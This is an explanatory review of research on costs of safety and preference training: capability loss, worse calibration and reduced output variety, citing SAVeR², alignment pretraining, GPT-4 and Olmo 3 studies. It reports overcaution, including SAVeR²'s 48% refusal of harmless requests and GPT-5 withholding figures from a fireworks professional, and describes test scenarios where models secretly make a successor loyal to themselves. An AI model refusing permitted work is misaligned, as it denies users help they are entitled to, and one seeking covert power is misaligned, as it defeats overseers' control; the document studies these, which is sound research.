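The theory makes testable predictions, though Young reports no experiments. Researchers should be able to measure the directions before safety training and predict which abilities will suffer most. In larger models, the tax should shrink for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry, where the same skill can be used for good or harm. The formula applies only to small changes, and training that lowers a MATH500 score from 81% to 10% is probably too large a change.

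### Rewarding safe reasoning

A newer method, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains the model on harmful requests and reasoning problems together and compares their gradients at each step. If the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees, it removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reasoning gradient. Otherwise it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. For example, it shortens a safety gradient of length 1 at 120 degrees to the reasoning gradient to 0.87. At 60 degrees it keeps the whole safety gradient, including the part that helps reasoning, which NSPO would discard.

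For mathematics and code, the rewards are the usual RLVR checks. For harmful requests, GPT-4o grades four things: whether the chain of thought assesses the request's safety, whether the output contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. These grades are judgements, as in Constitutional AI, rather than checks like a passed test, although the researchers call all of the rewards verifiable.

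SAVeR² raised the average safety score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 44% to 93%, while its average on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. On one of the five, LiveCodeBench, its score fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. These scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved ten fewer, and chance may explain part of the difference. The 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly, both on average and on LiveCodeBench. The full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost about 1 point on MMLU.

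The gradient projection contributed less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH500. The researchers also trained this model on STAR-1 with SFT, which lowered its scores by 4 points on average. Xie and colleagues had found a loss of 17 points when they used the same dataset on s1.1-7B. The tests differed, but the gap is another sign that the same safety dataset can reduce capability by different amounts.

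A larger drawback of SAVeR² was needless refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model with these scores refused 48% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 5% before training. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training and rewarded helpful answers to them, the refusal rate fell to 22%, but safety weakened slightly.

### Adding alignment material to pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tests a remedy that starts before the model becomes an assistant. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, such as following its developers' specification for a successor model or secretly making the successor loyal to itself.

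The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after both models went through the same SFT and DPO. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the assistant built from the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other assistant.

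Adding the documents to pretraining lowered scores by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven capability tests. Adding them throughout pretraining lowered the GSM8K score from 35% to 30%, while adding them only near the end left it at 36% or 37% but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of these differences.

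This remedy also addresses a different problem from refusal training. The questions measure a model's preference for actions such as deception or seeking power, not whether it will help someone build a weapon. Developers would still need to teach refusals, and the experiment doesn't show whether better pretraining would reduce the capability lost in doing so.

### Is the tax inherent?

For mathematics and code, the evidence suggests that the loss of capability comes mainly from crude data and methods. Training on DirectRefusal reduced capability sharply when Huang and colleagues updated all the weights, but only slightly when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a rank-1 addition on the same refusals. Xie and colleagues recovered most of the loss by rewording the data. If refusing harmful requests required giving up mathematical ability, these changes should not have helped so much.

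The argument that safety training need not make a model worse is weaker for usefulness as a whole. Needless refusals remained common even after SAVeR²'s extra training, and several remedies slightly reduced safety. Young's suggestion about chemistry is also reasonable, because a model that withholds dangerous details will sometimes fail a legitimate chemist, just as GPT-5 withheld numbers from a professional planning a fireworks display. No training method can avoid this loss of usefulness if the harmful and harmless uses need the same information. Algebra problems and most programming exercises don't have this overlap, though some computer-security work does.

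Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, to which researchers added safety training at the end. Leading developers mix safety and reasoning data in much larger training runs and rarely publish a version without safety training, so the amount of capability their models lose to it is unknown.

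## GPT-4: unchanged exam scores, worse calibration

Safety training can make a reasoning model visibly worse at mathematics. A loss of calibration is harder to notice, because a model can keep getting the same questions right while its confidence becomes less reliable. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the base version of GPT-4 with the version after RLHF. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison shows how a loss of capability can be missing from one measure and clear in another.

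### The two comparisons

OpenAI gave the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the US law school admission test to three sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more, falling on 15 and rising on 13. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Chance probably explains a good part of these changes, because some of the exams are short. The drop in microeconomics, for example, amounts to four questions out of 30.

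The prompts included worked examples, which help base models. OpenAI did not compare the models on written answers, because its prompts for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

The second comparison used part of MMLU. For every question, OpenAI recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the four options, then checked how often options with a given probability were correct. The probabilities closely matched these frequencies in the base model, but not after post-training (everything that follows pretraining). The expected calibration error, a standard measure of the mismatch, rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

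The same training greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects popular misconceptions, even though it made the model worse at estimating its own chance of being right. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the base model had not been through SFT either.

### How to compute calibration

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts a model's answers by confidence and divides them into groups, often ten. For each group, the curve plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model falls on the diagonal, since it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that diagonal:

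ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, which fall into five groups of 20.

| Group | Accuracy of both models | Confidence of model A | Gap | Confidence of model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 70% | 30 |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 5 | 86% | 31 |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 95% | 25 |
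| 4 | 85% | 80% | 5 | 99% | 14 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Both models are right 70% of the time, but model A has an ECE of 0.02 and model B an ECE of 0.20. They would score the same on a test that reports only accuracy. Given 100 answers from each model, someone who double-checks every answer below 90% confidence would check 80 of model A's and catch all 30 mistakes. They would check only 40 of model B's and miss nine of its 30 mistakes.

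A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Here, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 70% would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model B's confidence is somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because it rises with accuracy. A developer with enough marked answers could correct it by reading 86% as 55%.

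### Why confidence can change when answers don't

Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration. Suppose a text can continue in only two ways, and a model gives 80% probability to continuations that turn out right 60% of the time. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real continuation) is 0.78, and lowering the probability to 60% would cut this to 0.67. If rescaling the probabilities would still reduce the loss, training has not finished. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this kind of argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why base models tend to be well calibrated.

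Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) point out that SFT has the same objective as pretraining, so it should also produce good calibration when the example answers represent the task well. RLHF and DPO have a different objective. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer to a question a probability of 70%, and is right on 70% of similar questions. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point above the alternative and β is 0.5, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises the probability to about 95%. The most likely answer hasn't changed, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the model is now overconfident by 25 points. This would produce the pattern OpenAI found in GPT-4, though OpenAI did not test the cause.

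Xie and colleagues tried to confirm the theory by further training Qwen3-4B, a small assistant model, in three ways on the same data. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures are averages over seven tests.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
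| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly repaired the model's calibration. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the table gives little support for that. Both lowered the ECE, probably because accuracy rose, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show the effect of a first round. The SFT data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the repair may not extend to questions outside those tasks.

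The experiment does show why calibration matters in practice. The researchers had the model look up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original assistant, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, which lets a developer control the trade-off between the number of lookups and accuracy.

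Calibration also varies a lot among finished assistants. Of the five that Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.016 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B.

### Reward models that prefer a high number

Preference fine-tuning can also separately distort the confidence a model states in words or numbers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. SFT models used much of the scale, while their RLHF and DPO counterparts mostly gave ratings near the top.

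The researchers suspected the reward models, so they took pairs of good and bad answers from a public test set and attached random confidence ratings, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had a high rating than when it had a low one, even if the answer was bad. They also picked the bad answer over the good one much more often when the bad answer had a high rating and the good answer had a low one. Typical preference data contains few such ratings, so annotators probably never taught this preference directly. The researchers tested only numerical ratings, so we can't conclude that reward models also favour words like "certainly".

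The effect on measured calibration is less clear than the paper suggests. It reports that ordinary RLHF raised the ECE, but in its results for Llama 3 8B, the ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, for example, it fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Mistral 7B fits the claim better. When it answered directly, its ECE rose in five of six comparisons, though each time by less than 0.02. Accuracy also often rose, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment, and this can improve calibration by itself. A model that always claims to be 90% sure becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 90%.

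One of the two remedies that Leng and colleagues propose changes the reward during training. It scores the answer r without its confidence rating, compares that score with the recent average, and then adjusts it using the stated confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

At a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. On CommonsenseQA, this adjustment lowered Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05, with slightly higher accuracy. But the AUROC stayed at about 0.58, so the model had mostly learned to express less confidence overall, and its ratings still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

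### Tests that never reward "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer a broader explanation for confident errors. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to favour training that makes a model guess. RLVR can create the same incentive if its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

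They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect to gain 0.5 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure can expect to lose 1 point.

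The argument is about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different marking schemes. It also can't explain GPT-4's result on MMLU, where the probabilities covered only the four answer options and not abstaining. The researchers acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories.

Their theory also suggests that an assistant shouldn't keep all of a base model's calibration. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, because it is trained to imitate text in which people state birthdays. Training it to say "I don't know" would make its output less like that text but would serve users better.

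### When every sample agrees

Methods that estimate uncertainty by sampling several answers usually group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups:

entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers × log of that share)

Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0, an even split between two groups gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. Ten identical wrong answers therefore look completely certain. Liu calls this loss an alignment tax.

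Liu's figures of 40% and 79% for TruthfulQA questions with a single group come from Qwen3-14B. Liu got the 40% by comparing overlapping pairs of characters and the 79% by using a numerical measure of meaning. On 322 of the 790 questions, the wording varied but the meaning did not. Liu also compared models at different stages on the first 200 questions, using only the character measure. The table shows the share of questions with a single group.

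| Model family | Base | SFT | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not published | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% (after DPO) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% (after DPO and RLVR) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | not tested | not tested | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | not tested | not tested | 1.0% |

The effect is large only in Qwen3-14B, the one family with no available SFT version, so we can't tell how much of it came from preference fine-tuning. In the other families, complete collapse was uncommon by this measure.

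The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of model. Mistral 7B Instruct's figure rose from 1.0% to 78% when Liu grouped answers by meaning on a smaller set of 50 questions, but a slightly stricter threshold for counting two answers as the same reduced it to 14%. A second measure of meaning gave 92%. Liu treats this as independent confirmation, but the two measures' group counts were almost uncorrelated across questions (0.03), which is a reason to doubt that either count is stable. Liu also never applied the meaning measures to a base model, so it is unknown how much of the 79% results from training.

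The share of 50 questions with a single group also fell, from 32% to 8% by the character measure, when Liu let Qwen3-14B write up to 200 tokens instead of 40. Part of that fall occurred because longer texts have more room to differ. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that raising the temperature tends to add invalid text before it adds enough valid alternatives, so it is a poor way to restore variety.

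Lost variety explains only part of why sampling works badly on TruthfulQA. When all the sampled answers fall into one group, the AUROC is 0.5 by definition, but it was only 0.57 even on questions where they fell into several. Models often repeat the misconceptions that the benchmark tests consistently across samples. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60 over all questions against 0.55 for sampling, and 0.72 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. In the Zephyr family, this spread was still about two thirds of the base model's after DPO. The next-token probabilities therefore still contain some information about uncertainty after the model's answers have become more alike.

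### Can a prompt restore calibration?

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to state its confidence. Leng and colleagues cite earlier work in which better prompts improved stated confidence, but results are mixed. When Liu prompted a model to judge whether its own TruthfulQA answers were true, it labelled 89.7% of them true, and 41.9% were correct. The AUROC was 0.43, so the model's confidence was, if anything, higher for wrong answers. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.61.

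Xie and colleagues asked a similar question but got a more informative signal by using the probability of "Yes" instead of the reply. On trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 for all five assistants, which is good enough to decide which answers to check first. The ECE was still between 0.18 and 0.41, so the "Yes" values could not be trusted as probabilities.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Pasting an assistant's answer into a new conversation might therefore produce a more sceptical review, though a sycophantic model may defer to the user instead.

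Telling a model that it may abstain doesn't reliably stop it from guessing either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is only one example, from a 2024 model.

Methods that use answers marked right or wrong work better. Liu fitted a simple correction to the scores from next-token probabilities and reduced their ECE from 0.18 to 0.02 without retraining the model. Developers can do this easily, but chatbot users cannot.

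## Olmo 3: at which training stage answers lose their variety

When a model's answers become less varied, its uncertainty is harder to estimate, and it is less useful to anyone who wants ten different story ideas. Researchers noticed this loss of variety years ago but still disagree about which stage of training causes it.

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries less varied in wording and meaning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that the same study found no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions. In 2025, Peter West and Christopher Potts found that assistants did worse than their base models at generating random numbers and at games that reward unpredictable moves. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes that result and cites newer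 work in which models asked for a random draw settled on one answer, increasingly so after each stage of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes such failures to training models to follow instructions.

Researchers can compare Olmo 3's training stages directly because the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after each stage, along with the training data.

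### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One was the base model, and the other 12 belonged to three lines of training:

- The Think line produces a reasoning model. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million chains of thought and answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
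- The Instruct line produces an assistant that answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero line has six models, which went straight from the base model to RLVR with different kinds of reward.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the chains of thought, so their figures describe only the final answers. They measured the variety of word sequences, the average difference in meaning between two answers, how often answers contradicted one another, and the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 answers mean the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

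The table shows changes in the average difference in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line's answers lost most of their variety before it was trained on any preference comparisons. DPO then removed about a tenth of what remained, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues explain that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers are similar, so DPO has little difference to amplify. The two lines were also trained on different preference pairs, which could account for some of the gap.

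The Instruct figures need careful reading because the developers started that line from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had 38% of the variety left at that point, and this rose to 62% after a second round of SFT on the broader data. The 38-point "loss" is therefore a large loss followed by a partial recovery, and some of the variety that DPO then removed may have been variety the model had just regained. An Instruct line trained directly from the base model would settle this, but nobody has published one.

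RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make answers uniform, but the RL-Zero models had also changed little in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K's mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. When a judge compared their stories with the base model's, each side won about half the time. Their rewards came from checks rather than preferences, so we can't infer from this result what RLHF would have done.

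Most of the lost variety was in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. But the judge preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so quality rose greatly as variety fell.

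The Think line lost the most variety on TruthfulQA (79%) and on PRISM's conversations about values (78%). Its answers about values still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did not. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect several real points of view or incoherence.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, and nobody would want that variety back. To separate this effect from a real loss of ideas, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones:

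share due to real narrowing = fall in variety among correct answers / fall in variety among all answers

Suppose a base model's answers differ from one another by 0.30 on average, and its correct answers by 0.20 (these numbers are invented). After training, the figures are 0.10 and 0.08. Variety has fallen by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct answers, so 60% of the loss is real narrowing and 40% comes from removing mistakes.

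The share depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, where there are many ways to satisfy an instruction, and 57% to 64% on the mathematics tests. On MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems, it was 38% and under 10% respectively. These figures are approximate because the second measurement includes only questions that a model answered correctly at least twice, so the base model's average may cover easier questions than the assistants' averages.

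Less variety among correct answers limits the gains from a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. This voting works only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Much of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 points for the Think model with its reasoning switched off.

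### Counting variety only among good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object to measuring variety without regard to quality at all. Random tokens are as varied as text can be, and they are useless. They propose counting only answers that are both good and different:

effective diversity = number of different valid answers / number of answers generated

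They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task specified a program's input but not what the program should do with it. Models from the Llama and Tülu families wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs.

Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on effective diversity, but most of that advantage came from models trained with reinforcement learning. DPO models did not differ significantly from SFT models. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more repetitive output than the SFT models.

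An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an SFT model and a preference-trained model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 12 that work, 10 of them distinct, and the preference-trained model writes 24 that work, 15 of them distinct. The preference-trained model has the higher effective diversity, 47% against 31%, but only 63% of its working programs are distinct, compared with 83% of the SFT model's.

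Which figure matters depends on the user. The preference-trained model is more useful to someone who will generate 32 programs and discard the broken ones, but the SFT model may be more useful to someone who already has a working program and wants a different one. A program only had to run to count as "valid", which is a weak requirement.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference training made stories more alike in content but more varied in wording, as it did in Olmo 3. When they weighted the differences in content by quality, the preference-trained models again scored higher. GPT-4.1 mini rated both quality and similarity, so this result depends on how closely readers would agree with its ratings.

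### Switching off the visible reasoning

The Think model's answers may lack variety partly because it writes out a chain of thought first, which could lead it to the same conclusion every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but variety hardly changed. The two clearest increases, on stories and IFEval, each recovered only about 15% of the variety lost since the base model. The researchers conclude that the sameness comes from the model's weights, which training had already changed, rather than from the reasoning format. That conclusion is reasonable, though the model had little training in answering this way.

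They overstate their result when they say the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is in use. They tested only one such change and did not try asking the model for varied answers.

### Annotators' taste for the familiar

These comparisons show at which stage variety is lost, but not what in the preference data might cause the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss to typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things they had encountered before and judged text to be more truthful when it was easy to process. Annotators with the same tendencies would favour conventional answers even when others were just as good.

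To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers then tested whether people found an answer more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability, using this formula:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

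An α of zero means no bias. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, another large base model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 means that an answer whose tokens were typically 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's would win 64% of the time. The preference is mild, like those for length and agreement. Some of it may reflect quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable.

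Even a mild bias can have a large effect after training. With this reward, the exact solution to the RLHF objective becomes

new probability = (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β), rescaled to add up to 1

Any positive α therefore raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model tells three coffee jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and no annotator thinks any of them is worse than the others. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, which rescale to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, so the third joke nearly disappears.

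In the simpler account of RLHF, equally good answers earn equal rewards and so keep their original proportions. Typicality bias explains how those proportions can change, because it gives equally good answers different rewards. But the formula only exaggerates differences in probability that the model already has, so if the three jokes had each started at one third, they would have stayed there.

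The derivation doesn't predict how much variety a real model will lose. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is far larger in magnitude for long texts, so we can't put their estimate of 0.57 into the formula. Their measurement is good evidence that the bias exists, and the derivation shows what it would do. Researchers could test this directly by removing the bias from a preference dataset, training a model on each version and comparing the results.

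### Is the sameness already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues trace the lack of variety to pretraining. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, chosen because *Artificial Hivemind* had found that models answered them in similar ways. They used Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 in two sizes each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

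After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The later stages also hardly changed which requests produced the most uniform answers, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next. But the researchers left out the base models because those models don't reliably answer requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT created the sameness or revealed what was already there.

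To find out, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Even so, the trained model had a favourite image for every topic except hope. The researchers then retrained it with one extra metaphor per topic.

| Image in the extra metaphor | Share of the model's new metaphors that used it |
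|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common | 1–12% |
| An implausible food | It failed to learn any of them |

For example, after training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify a habit from pretraining but can't introduce a new one. But their own follow-up shows that SFT can teach a new habit, though less easily than it strengthens an old one. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Those repetitions were less than 1% of the examples, though training went through the examples up to 15 times.

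Fortier and colleagues also tested base models with no fine-tuning. When the prompt introduced a metaphor about time, the continuations varied widely, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. The continuations were much more alike when the prompt began like an assistant's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." The table shows each model's most common image under that prompt.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
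|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Time is by far the most extreme case, and most of the other favourites appeared in fewer than half of the metaphors. When the prompt included examples about nature, the images shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. An image that dominated in the base model also did not always dominate after fine-tuning.

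The evidence is also narrow. It covers one kind of writing on five topics, and the researchers fine-tuned only one model, using about a thousand examples, whereas developers use millions. They did not study the pretraining data in depth, but in a preliminary check they found that how often an image appears in that data doesn't by itself predict convergence.

Another possible explanation for the last experiment is that recent pretraining data contains many answers from earlier assistants, so a base model given "Sure! Happy to help." may continue as those assistants did. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others. If this is right, some of the sameness in today's base models comes from the fine-tuning of older models.

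### Fine-tuning can widen variety too

If fine-tuning always narrowed a model, the choice of data would matter little. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with survey answers, for which the right amount of variety is known. They compared the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

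If people split evenly between two options, two people picked at random agree half the time. If a model picks one option 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Dividing the model's rate by the people's rate gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

They tested four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They then used SFT to train each model on real people's answers. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. But training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. One Qwen model's ratio started close to the human level and rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

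On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than human programmers did, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Training on human solutions with the same method brought all four closer to the human level of variety.

The researchers also prove that this must happen if training succeeds. The gap between the two chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. If the divergence falls to 0.01, for example, the chances differ by at most 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't establish how much data a model needs to reach such a low divergence, and it doesn't guarantee varied answers if the example answers are themselves too uniform.

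Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested that last case directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

They also found that larger models lose more variety. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the pattern reversed among the finished assistants. The researchers attribute this to larger models fitting the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. However, the finished assistants had been through more than SFT, so this comparison can't show that SFT caused the effect.

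### Which claims conflict

Several of these findings disagree only because the studies measured different things. Shypula and colleagues counted the number of distinct good answers per attempt, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers differed from one another. Both found that training can greatly improve quality while good answers become more alike.

Liu's conclusion that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not is harder to reconcile with the Think line's 62% loss of variety at SFT. Liu measured shared wording in other models, so the figures for individual stages may be right for those models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) presents them as a general rule, which they don't support.

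Typicality bias can't directly explain the Think line's loss of variety either, because that loss came before any preference training. It could have contributed indirectly through the example answers used for SFT, which came from two models that had already been through post-training. If preference data had made those models' answers less varied, the Think line would have learned the narrower range from them. The bias is a more plausible explanation for the 23 points that the Instruct line lost at DPO, though no experiment has measured how much of that loss it caused.

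Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse SFT data may not directly solve the sameness of answers, while Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing the data from many different models. The evidence favours Karouzos and colleagues. In Olmo 3, a second round of SFT on broader data recovered about 40% of the lost variety. In the experiments of Skobelev and of Springer, the variety of answers depended on the training data.

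Fortier and colleagues have a stronger case about which answers survive. The model in their experiment kept choosing the river when a sandwich was also an option. Typicality bias would favour the river too, since it rewards answers that are already probable under the base model. Most plausibly, pretraining makes some answers more likely than others, and the later data and training methods determine how far those answers displace the rest.

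### Changing the training to keep variety

The Think and Instruct lines ended up with almost equally little variety, so broader SFT data alone may not be enough. Karouzos and colleagues therefore think developers will also need to change the training method.

One option is to reverse the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the new model's answers, so it stays small even when the new model stops giving an answer that the reference model used to give. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the new model gives only one of them, the penalty is 0.69. The reversed version averages over the reference model's answers, so in this example it would be infinite. However, Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anthony GX-Chen and others in which common reward settings could concentrate a model's answers under either version.

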